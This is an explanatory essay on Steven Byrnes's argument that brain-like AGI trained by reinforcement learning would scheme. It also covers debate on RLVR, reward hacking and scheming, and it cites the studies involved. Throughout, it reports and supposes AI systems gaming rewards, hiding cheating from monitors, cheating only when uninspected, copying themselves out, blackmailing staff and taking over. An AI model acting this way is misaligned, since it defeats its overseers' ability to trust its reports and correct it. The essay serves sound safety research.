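# Steven Byrnes's "Foom & Doom 2": why aligning brain-like AGI is hard

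## What Byrnes argues and what "brain-like AGI" means

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims match what their makers intended. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on it as a research fellow at the institute Astera and is particularly interested in the brain's algorithms. On 23 June 2025 he published two long posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked discussion sites that host much of the debate about AI risk. The first is about "foom", forum slang for a sudden leap in AI ability. In the second, *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that the AI produced by this leap will deceive the people who run it and will not care whether they live, unless someone finds a new technical idea first.

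Byrnes takes the scenario of a sudden leap from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field, within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes accepts most of this. He expects large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to stop short of general intelligence, and a different kind of AI to overtake them. He guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could train the new kind to human level. Once it did anything impressive, he thinks, getting it to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. He allows up to two years between the point where the new method still looks irrelevant and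 the arrival of superintelligence, which is a little slower than the classic scenario. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026), he loosely guessed that this would happen in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes is correspondingly pessimistic. Liron Shapira gives Byrnes's probability of doom as 90% in *The man who might solve AI alignment*, an interview for the show Doom Debates. But Byrnes does not think the technical problem is unsolvable, and he spends his working time on it.

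### How a brain-like AGI would decide

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a future AI that can invent sciences from nothing and carry large projects through for years, as humans do, using the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. The term does not refer to spiking neural networks, which mimic the electrical pulses of neurons, to a copy of somebody's brain, or to a search modelled on evolution. Such an AI would learn the way we do, but it need not have human drives, so it might have none of our reasons for being decent.

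Byrnes classes the method as a yet-to-be-invented version of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, training makes behaviour that earns a numerical reward more likely. The rest of the name is easiest to explain with an example of a single decision.

The system has a world model, learned from experience, which predicts the likely consequences of a plan. The plan may be as large as studying chemistry to get into medical school or as small as moving an arm to scratch a nose. Another learned component, the value function or critic, scores those consequences by estimating how much reward they will bring. In this vocabulary, the system "wants" a plan when the critic scores it highly. The system carries out a plan with a high score and drops one with a low score to consider another. The reward function, a rule in the code, applies only after the system has acted. It determines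 how much reward the result earns, and the difference between that reward and the critic's estimate is used to correct the critic.

The textbook form of this correction, temporal difference learning, fits on a line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the critic's score for situation s, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next situation. The number γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards, and α sets how far each error moves the score. Suppose the critic scored a situation at 8, the reward turns out to be 3, and no further rewards follow. The error is −5, and with α at 0.1 the score drops to 7.5. Correcting the score afterwards is good enough for most mistakes, but it comes too late for an act that nobody can undo, such as the system sending a copy of itself elsewhere or rewriting its own reward function.

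Byrnes finds the same division of labour in the brain. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the anatomy he proposes. A learning subsystem, chiefly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts close to blank and builds the world model and the plans. A steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards according to rules that evolution has largely fixed. The essay's author finds some support in a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its specific instructions there. This support is indirect, and the author calls the theory far from validated in its details. Byrnes notes that many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

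In an AI, the steering part would be a section of source code where programmers put the reward function. Whatever the system came to want would trace back, directly or indirectly, to what they wrote there. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever, and it would not develop a desire for justice on its own.

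### Why MuZero and not a language model

Byrnes thinks MuZero is a better guide than LLMs to how safe a brain-like AGI would be, though he doesn't expect such an AGI to match either exactly. His reason is that the two choose actions differently. MuZero makes a move because a search through its learned model found that the move leads to a high score, whereas an LLM, according to Byrnes, produces a word mainly because people produce that word in similar contexts.

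The difference comes from how developers train LLMs. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text, without any reward. Its predictions are also its behaviour, so a model that expects the letter "a" outputs "a". Byrnes calls this imitative learning. A model with only this training, called a "base model", continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the largest island in Indonesia, it might continue with more trivia questions and a request to hand in the answer sheets.

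Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the LLM useful. People label outputs as good or bad, a second model learns to predict those labels, and training shifts the LLM towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers often add a "KL penalty", which grows as the LLM's output probabilities move away from those it had after pretraining, to keep the change mild. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks where a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or code that has to pass tests, and reinforces whatever gets the result.

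LLMs therefore use RL too, and differ from MuZero in how much they rely on it. Byrnes sees RLHF and RLVR as ways of selecting among habits already learned in pretraining, whereas RL in a brain-like AGI would have to build those habits from scratch.

In a reply under the post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the two kinds of system can differ a great deal in ways that matter for alignment. But he expects many safety techniques to carry over, including RLHF, interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) and control (keeping an untrusted AI from doing damage). He also thinks that anyone who builds a MuZero-like AGI will probably use LLMs as a component of it. That second prediction seems to be the bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. If it holds, AI won't divide neatly into imitative and planning systems, and a lot will depend on how much of the LLM's human-derived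 behaviour the planner retains.

### Two explanations for competence

Byrnes restated the core of his case in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. The optimist objects that ruthlessness is a strangely specific trait to expect in a randomly chosen mind. Byrnes agrees, but replies that minds are not chosen at random. Random actions would have practically no chance of founding a company and running it for years, or of inventing a new branch of science, so if an AI can do either, something about how it selects its actions must explain its success. He sees only two candidates that work in practice.

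Byrnes distinguishes two ways an AI can act competently, imitation and consequentialism. An AI that learns to predict and copy what a skilled person would do picks up human competence and a good part of ordinary human decency, which is roughly why Byrnes thinks current LLMs seem nice. A consequentialist AI, such as an RL agent or a planning algorithm, has preferences about how things turn out and searches for actions that bring those outcomes about. Byrnes considers such algorithms ruthless by default, because the search keeps any action that scores well, and honesty or kindness counts only if it affects the score. If the algorithm has the harmless-sounding goal that the human should be happy, forcibly drugging the human becomes a promising plan.

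His evidence is the experience of people who built such systems before LLMs took over the field. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026), he retells a case from a 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. A graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm to breed a program that would play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The winning program requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. Byrnes excludes evolutionary search from "brain-like", so the case is an analogy, but it does show the mechanism he has in mind, in which a wide search is guided by a score and nothing rules out unwanted solutions.

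Byrnes argues that an AI clever enough to understand what its programmers meant won't necessarily act on that understanding. He goes through an RL or planning algorithm step by step and finds no point where the programmers' intention enters the calculation. The algorithm selects actions by their score under the reward function as written, and it would do so even if the system understood the intention perfectly.

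Byrnes expects LLMs to reach a dead end, but his conclusion that ruthlessness is the default does not depend on it. He argues that if LLMs continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human data, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence. If developers do get LLMs to superintelligence, he argues, it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialist search. The essay in Asterisk takes a narrower position, that Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large LLMs prove sufficient. The two positions are compatible, because the argument about search could hold even if the neuroscience proved irrelevant.

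A commenter under the February post objected that Byrnes had not argued that there are only two candidate routes to superintelligence. Byrnes conceded that conventional hand-written programming can also do impressive things, but he doubts that it leads to superintelligence. He said that if another approach plausibly did, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a decent reason to forecast that no other approach will succeed, but a weak reason to rule one out. It also fits poorly with his expectation that the decisive kind of AI will come from obscure work that few people take seriously.

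The commenter then suggested mixed approaches. Developers could let a very capable model think at length, keep its best and most decent outputs, and train the next model on those. Or they could build LLMs into a larger conventional program. Byrnes replied that the retraining loop would also train on its own errors and compound them, and that LLMs cope badly with a whole new field of knowledge that exists only in their prompt. He acknowledged that these objections concern whether the methods would work, not whether they would be safe, and he assumes that people are already trying the loop. He allowed that it might be good news if the loop did reach superintelligence.

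Another commenter pointed out that people revise their beliefs all the time because something surprised them, and that this kind of learning looks like neither imitation nor goal-seeking. In Byrnes's account, this is learning to predict the world, which builds the world model. He thinks a world model by itself contains facts but no desires.

### Ahmed in the queue

*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the gap between facts and wants with an observer who has no innate social drives. The observer sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue and learns that this is possible, that Ahmed presumably wants something, that he gets ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. The observer has a reason to join the queue only if they already wanted ice cream, because the new knowledge is just a means of getting it.

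Even if the observer worked out everything Ahmed believes and hopes for, this would only add to the observer's store of facts. Hunters and soldiers, as Byrnes points out, think hard about the minds of those they are about to kill. Most people, though, would feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or decide that the ice-cream window is for losers. Because they have innate drives to fit in and follow norms, what they see also changes what they want. People are more likely to try skateboarding if their hero takes it up, and less likely if they see someone they despise doing it. Human imitation therefore depends on what people want, and so, in Byrnes's account, ultimately on reward, whereas imitation in pretraining does not.

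A brain-like AGI with an ordinary reward function would be like the observer without social drives. It could learn a lot from people, including what pleases them, and it would queue politely as long as queuing was the best way to get the ice cream. Byrnes has argued with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett over whether an agent that gains from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. Byrnes thinks it won't, unless it cares about cooperation for its own sake. He gives much the same answer to people who trust laws and markets to make selfish AGIs behave well. In the July 2026 FAQ, he grants that such systems would behave well at first because it would benefit them, but he expects this to end once they are numerous and capable enough to run the world without us.

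Humans are a difficult case for the theory because, by Byrnes's own account, they choose their actions through RL and search, yet most of them are not ruthless. He takes this as a sign that evolution found an unusual reward function that makes other people matter to us, and that a solution for AI therefore probably exists. This is why the FAQ's title calls RL and search a terrifying way to build AGI, and he expressly does not call it certain to be fatal. He says "probably" because, as he wrote under the February post, making a kind person may, for all he knows, also require a childhood in a human body, among other people and at human speed. He does not think developers could feasibly give an AI that.

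## Why today's language models seem nice, and whether stronger ones would

Byrnes grants that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, is basically nice, and he finds it implausible that it is secretly plotting. But he expects future AGI to scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to act against its overseers. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes this difference to where each kind of AI gets its abilities. He argues that an LLM gets both its competence and its decency from imitating people.

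Byrnes calls the way pretraining turns observations into behaviour a "magical transmutation" because he sees no counterpart in the brain. We perceive other people's actions as sights and sounds, but our own actions are commands to muscles in the arm or larynx, and no simple rule translates one into the other. An LLM needs no such translation. The behaviour it copies is also mostly sincere. Kindness in internet text is rarely the first step of a callous scheme, so someone who sees Claude being kind can draw much the same conclusion as they would about a person.

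One commenter doubted Byrnes's claim that human imitation always depends on reward. The commenter argued that infants seem to pick up the idea that hidden objects still exist from the people around them, without any reward, and might pick up kindness the same way. Byrnes replied that chicks also understand that hidden objects still exist, even without ever meeting another animal. He added that there is no culture where people are kind merely because it has never occurred to them to be mean. The commenter conceded the general point.

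Yudkowsky objects from the pessimistic side, arguing in a 2023 essay that LLMs are predictors rather than imitators. He often compares an LLM to an actress behind a mask, who could play a kind character without being kind. Byrnes thinks this picture relies too much on human prediction, in which we expect something and then separately decide what to do about it. A base model doesn't make that separate decision. But he accepts that LLMs can generalise in unhuman ways, as when Microsoft's early Bing chatbot made death threats, and that much of what they imitate is fiction and data dumps.

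### Counting in bits

Byrnes says that when an LLM outputs something that forms part of a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that it is imitating what humans would output in similar circumstances, and the other 1% is the training after pretraining. He supports this with the example of a difficult mathematical proof, using numbers he describes as somewhat made up. He counts each doubling of the chance of success as one bit.

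| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 95% of the total, which is close enough to 99% for an invented example. In a second interview with Liron Shapira, in early 2026, Byrnes gave rougher estimates of about ten bits for RLVR and hundreds or thousands for pretraining. He based the ten bits on a finding that an untuned model, given a thousand attempts, usually reaches the answer that the RLVR model gets on its first. He also warned against comparing the two stages by how much computing power they use. An RLVR attempt can run for minutes and then only be marked right or wrong, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every word, so he expects RLVR to change the model's weights much less.

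Bits are a fair measure of how much each training stage narrows down the possible outputs, but a poor measure of where mathematical insight comes from. A model that picks evenly among 50,000 word fragments has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷ of producing any particular run of ten. The first line of the proof is therefore enough to reach Byrnes's 10⁻⁵⁰, mostly through spelling and grammar. For a proof of realistic length, pretraining's share of the bits would exceed 99% almost regardless of what RL had taught.

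The measure is even weaker for safety. Raising a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 99% takes fewer than seven bits, so ten bits of RLVR would be enough to turn a rarely deceptive model into a mostly deceptive one. Byrnes can accept this, because his account of how RLVR affects niceness depends on a small amount of training having a large effect.

### Three pie charts

That account takes the form of three schematic pie charts, which are not based on measurements. They divide an LLM's behaviour into lasting niceness, niceness before a "treacherous turn" (when a schemer stops pretending because it can now succeed), and incoherent or grumpy behaviour.

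The first chart shows a model after pretraining. Lasting niceness far outweighs the treacherous kind, but much of the behaviour is incoherent. The second chart shows the model after RLHF, which selects for behaviour that people like. This removes most of the incoherence, but raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so both grow and the ratio between them stays the same. If the shares started at 45% lasting, 5% treacherous and 50% incoherent, removing the incoherent half would double the other two to 90% and 10%, still a ratio of nine to one. Byrnes thinks LLMs were at about this stage in mid-2024, when people said that Claude seemed nice and asked what there was to worry about.

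RLVR selects for success at a task by any means that work, and in the third chart the treacherous share grows while the other two shrink. Byrnes bases this partly on his general argument about search and partly on reports from heavy users that "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Those reports are evidence that the models cheat, but they don't establish that the models plan betrayal.

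Byrnes suggests thinking of RLVR as having an exchange rate between the competence a model gains and the lasting niceness it loses. Developers can certainly reduce the loss, for example by fixing faulty training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted to using. Byrnes does not know whether they can eliminate it. He points out that whatever a model is trying to do, it could probably do it better by sending out a secret copy of itself to gather resources, if that option were available.

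A commenter who expects LLMs to reach superintelligence cited Anthropic's record in reply. Claude 3.7 visibly gamed its tasks when people used it, Anthropic worked on the problem, and Claude 4 gamed them much less. The commenter argued that to be dangerous after such improvements, a model would have to cheat only in selected situations and avoid detection during training, which takes far more sophistication. Byrnes agreed that there is room for improvement and that developers can deal with obvious cheating by ordinary means. He is concerned about the treacherous turn, which training cannot correct because the first occurrence is already too late. He thinks current LLMs already have enough situational awareness for one to be possible in principle.

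Google's October 2026 account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gives some support to both. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, and it rarely tried to game its grading during training. But when a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention more than tripled. Byrnes would expect good visible behaviour from current LLMs anyway, so the good results do little to settle the argument about later ones.

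### Does RLVR add abilities?

If RLVR only chooses among habits that a model learned from human text, the human influence should remain strong. Byrnes cites one study that measured this, though he is not sure how far to trust results from outside the big laboratories. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Most were open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with success chance p it equals

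1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a model that succeeds 1% of the time scores 1% at one attempt and about 92% at 256.

The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after it with 128 attempts. In one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues also read correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger RL runs, or RL with many turns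 of interaction with an environment, would do the same.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reply so far. RLVR typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. One success in eight suggests a success chance of one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise the score and only narrows the variety of solutions. In their runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised first-attempt success on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A falling total can hide real gains, since some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number were no longer solved. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only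 on problems it had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

The gains are modest. The best method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of thirty. On the other three benchmarks it gained at most 0.4 points. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts about three times in four, so the problems described as "unsolvable" may often have been ones the model could solve, but rarely. That would fit Byrnes's ten bits quite well.

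The same reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can be described as sharpening old skills or as adding abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, so making each step more reliable lets a model complete chains that were out of reach. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes twenty steps in a row about 1% of the time, but at 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the result depends on how close the model already was to the task. There is also some evidence, from *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), that RLVR changes the outputs a model favours but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

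Under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes named results that would confuse him, which he described as weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used RLVR alone and got a model that was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if RLVR had made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model still behaved well. He would "maybe" be confused if RLVR produced results that had odds of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the original model. RLVR could meet this last condition just by making a model more reliable, since a model that gets each step right 80% of the time has about a 10⁻⁹⁷ chance of getting every step of a thousand-step task right. The first two results would tell us more because they directly test whether good behaviour survives without the human influence.

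### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

All these experiments used small models, and the laboratories' best systems have since gone much further. By early 2026, Byrnes had revised his language. He told Shapira that he used to say LLMs would "plateau", but that this was never the right word, since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now says that in some respects LLMs will never match a human brain. He admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have expected less of them.

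He argued that LLMs succeeded at Olympiad problems because tens of thousands of these problems have been published, they draw on a limited stock of techniques, and LLMs generalise well enough to handle almost any new one. An early test on research mathematics fitted this explanation. In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?*, a mathematician reports that LLMs fully solved two of ten research problems, the ones close to published work.

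The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain this way. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. After an unreleased Claude model made an earlier advance on the distribution of prime numbers, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that the hypothesis itself was still no closer to a solution.

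No human had written these proofs, so "what humans would output in similar circumstances" explains them only if "similar" is read very broadly. The proofs refute the idea that LLMs can only rework known results, but not Byrnes's narrower claim. He told Shapira that an LLM on the verge of a new mathematical concept might well find it, but could not then spend months building on it without lasting changes to its weights. Proofs are also unusually good targets for search, because a computer can check them. If the models found these proofs through heavy RL and search, they are moving away from imitation and towards the kind of AI that Byrnes fears.

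The imitation account still fits models' behavior fairly well where no such check exists. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its staff on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

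### A gradual transition

This mixture makes Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes more persuasive. He expects a continuous transition from LLMs to systems like MuZero, because weaker versions would come before a full AGI of that type. He notes that the field's earlier move from pure RL agents to LLMs caused no large discontinuity in benchmark scores. Byrnes had called this view baffling, given how differently the two kinds of system behave from a safety standpoint. Greenblatt answered that a gradual change can still make a large difference.

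Byrnes doubts that RLHF would carry over, since a brain-like AGI would have no pretrained habits for it to select. This argument is stronger if the new AI is built from scratch than if it includes an LLM, as Greenblatt expects. Another commenter noted that gradual development would let researchers test their methods on each intermediate system as developers add the dangerous ingredients. But the commenter expected the last ingredient to be the most likely to break those methods, when failure could be irreversible.

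Byrnes says he can understand the relative hopefulness of some writers, including RLHF pioneer Paul Christiano, only by picturing Claude getting steadily smarter and losing its quirks. Christiano has since sounded much less hopeful. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he sees a high risk of AI taking over within three years. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is close to Byrnes's third pie chart. Christiano's warning supports Byrnes's fear of RL more than his belief that LLMs are a dead end, because three years leaves little time for an unknown method to overtake them.

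### Either imitation or superintelligence

Byrnes thinks LLMs will either remain imitators and never reach superintelligence, or get there through RL and search and lose what made them safe. He expects this loss because a model working far beyond human knowledge has no human text to imitate, so it needs another way to select which of its new ideas to keep. He argues that selecting them by their results would make the model steadily more ruthless, and he expects that without such selection its errors would pile up until it got worse. He doubts that LLMs can learn in this lasting way at all.

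Several commenters thought Byrnes had overlooked a middle possibility, in which an LLM becomes good at pursuing goals but the goals stay human. One put the chance of this above 50%, at least for AGI, and was more nervous about superintelligence. Developers would first train the model to have a good character, like a scientist or entrepreneur who achieves a great deal and avoids anything very dangerous. They would then continue the character training as the model learned. The commenter argued that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and that this often strengthens those values.

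Byrnes replied that he doubts any such character would survive unlimited learning, because the influence of pretraining would shrink towards zero. This argument from quantity has the same weakness as counting bits, since a small part of a system can have a large effect if it helps choose what the rest learns. But the comparison with people is also less reassuring than it looks. In Byrnes's account, human social drives belong to a part of the brain that learning does not rewrite, and they keep supplying rewards throughout life, whereas an LLM's good character is stored in the same weights that further training would change.

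## Writing a reward function that does not teach deception

In a brain-like AGI, a short piece of source code would play the role of those innate drives. Byrnes pictures a code repository with an empty space labelled "reward function". In *Foom & Doom 2*, he claims that nobody knows what to write there to produce an AGI that won't try to kill everyone.

Byrnes expects this gap to bring back a worry from the 2010s, when writers on AI risk often compared AI to a genie that grants a wish as worded and ignores what the wisher meant. After ChatGPT came out, the comparison began to look silly, because people who ask an LLM how to make paperclips get sensible help. Matthew Barnett has argued that GPT-4 generally does what he means rather than what he literally asks, and that this is evidence that the problem was easier than the early writers thought. Byrnes replies that LLMs get this common sense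 from imitating people, which a brain-like AGI would not do. Its desires would come from its reward function, which is code that a computer runs as written.

RL researchers have seen this failure many times. OpenAI once trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, which scored more than finishing the race. The learning algorithm worked well, but the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted.

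### When the reward is wrong and when the critic is

Byrnes calls the boat's behaviour outer misalignment, also known as specification gaming or reward hacking. This means the reward function itself rewards something the programmer didn't want. Similarly, an agent rewarded for writing code that passes its tests can get the reward by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

In inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation, the critic's score for a plan differs from the reward function's, which can happen when the plan is unlike anything the system has tried. Byrnes's clearest example, in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would score the drug as good, but their critic scores it as bad, and the critic's score determines what they do.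 Some people go further and in effect edit their reward function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. We consider this sensible in people, but a programmer whose AI did the same would lose the main way to predict what the AI will want.

LLM researchers often worry about inner misalignment in general, because they train a model before deploying it, so a mistaken generalisation can persist. In a brain-like AGI, the reward function would keep correcting the critic after every action. Byrnes therefore thinks inner misalignment matters only when an action can't be undone, such as building another AGI, or when the system deliberately avoids an experience, like the drug, so the reward function never corrects the critic about it.

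This is a sensible way to divide up the problem, but it doesn't make inner misalignment minor, because an AI takeover would itself be an irreversible action. And the correction helps only where the reward function can detect the mistake.

### A judge trained on human approval

An obvious approach, borrowed from RLHF, is to train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its output as the reward. Byrnes considers this in an imagined dialogue with an LLM researcher, who asks why the same method wouldn't work for a brain-like AGI.

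Byrnes answers that RLHF only slightly adjusts an LLM's existing behaviour, whereas the reward in a brain-like AGI would have to build all the behaviour from scratch. That takes much stronger optimisation, and strong optimisation exploits the classifier's mistakes. Even in LLMs, training too hard against the reward model produces outputs that score well but make no sense.

The imaginary researcher reasonably objects that when an LLM over-optimises its reward, it prints "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless, and asks why a brain-like AGI should fail dangerously instead.

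Byrnes attributes the difference to the quality of the learning algorithm. Today's RL works well for chess and Pac-Man but badly in many other settings. The brain's version, he argues, can learn from rare rewards and carry out plans nobody has tried before, sometimes succeeding the first time, as with a moon landing or a palace coup. An algorithm that powerful, with a faulty reward, would produce a capable agent with strange goals. Limiting the optimisation would prevent this, but it would also prevent the system from becoming capable. In RLHF the limit has no such drawback, because the model gets worse without it.

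### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes also objects to reward functions that depend only on outward actions and their results, and his objection would apply even to a very good classifier. He calls these reward functions "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied behaviour and set thoughts aside. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025) puts both game scores and RLHF classifiers in this category. A programmer may intend a penalty for lying, but the penalty applies only when the reward function detects the lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught.

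A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could shape what an agent learns. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 6, undetected cheating earns 10, and detected cheating earns −20. Inspectors check half of the work and detect all the cheating in that half. The second column of results is for a penalty of −200 instead of −20.

| Policy | Average reward, penalty −20 | Average reward, penalty −200 |
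|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 6 | 6 |
| Always cheat | −5 | −95 |
| Cheat only when uninspected | 8 | 8 |

Both penalties make honesty much better than constant cheating. Neither affects the third policy, because an agent that follows it never pays the penalty.

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell when somebody is inspecting its work. If it guesses right with probability q, and cheats whenever it thinks nobody is looking, its average reward is 15q − 7 with the smaller penalty. That beats honesty only if q is above about 87%, or about 98% with the larger penalty. Heavy penalties help against an agent that is unsure, but they also give it more reason to get better at guessing. OpenAI has published examples of current LLMs reasoning about whether hidden tests or a monitor would catch them.

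Byrnes argues that training can teach deception even without scheduled inspections. An AI can't learn to follow rules without sometimes breaking them, and no supervisor catches every violation, especially in borderline cases. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules." He also describes a gradual progression from flattery to manipulation, and from leaving out a minor detail to covering one's tracks. After criticism in the comments, he gave this last point less emphasis and noted that it isn't decisive.

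Byrnes argues that small deceptions become a takeover threat once the AI can secretly send out a copy of itself. If the AI wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters. If the AI wants reward for its own sake, the copy could blackmail the staff. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since RL often fails to find the best available strategy.

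An LLM has already shown a mild version of this problem in a Google training run where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking fell by 61% in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the change. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the numbers don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

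The result supports one step of Byrnes's argument, that penalising the visible sign of an offence can remove the sign without stopping the offence. But it doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since a penalty can make certain words rarer without the model planning it. It also provides little evidence about what a system would want if all its desires came from reward.

Other experiments on LLMs show that reward hacking doesn't reliably lead to worse behaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* recounts a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that learned to hack real coding tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious actors. Three remedies worked, including more varied safety training. Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated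 the experiment with open models. Their models consistently learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests and some runs. When they added the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the models still hacked, and their written reasoning falsely described an honest attempt at the problem. Byrnes can attribute the lack of consistent wider misbehaviour to the good influence of pretraining, so his theory is hard to test on LLMs.

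### Better judges, wider training and traps

Christiano suggested in 2022 that a reward function could get smarter alongside the agent it trains, an idea that relies on judging usually being easier than doing. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might stop a comparably powerful AI from drifting very far, but he argues that they would still miss some things, so the AI would still learn to want not to get caught. I think he is right that the usual comparison between judging and doing misleads here. A finished proof is easy to check because everything relevant is on the page, whereas an AI that is hiding something has a reason to keep the evidence from whoever is checking.

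A related suggestion is to write the rules in plain language. A commenter under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) pointed out that LLM developers already do this. They give a written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to another LLM, which interprets it and produces the reward. This is a strong answer to the literal genie problem, because the judge would recognize that circling a lagoon isn't racing. It helps less with concealment, because the judge can only score the evidence it receives, however well it interprets a rule against deception.

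Developers might also train the AI in many different environments, hoping that honesty is the one habit that works in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a mathematical toy model, suggests this could backfire. In the model, an agent can learn skills specific to each task or learn to reason about what earns reward. Reasoning about reward is useful in every environment, so under plausible settings, adding environments makes it more likely to dominate. The post's author stresses that the assumptions are unrealistic, and said in the comments that an agent that reasons about reward might still behave well.

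Byrnes also does not expect the AI to prefer honesty just because it is the simpler rule. MuZero's critic can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, so an AGI could surely learn an exception to honesty for when nobody is watching.

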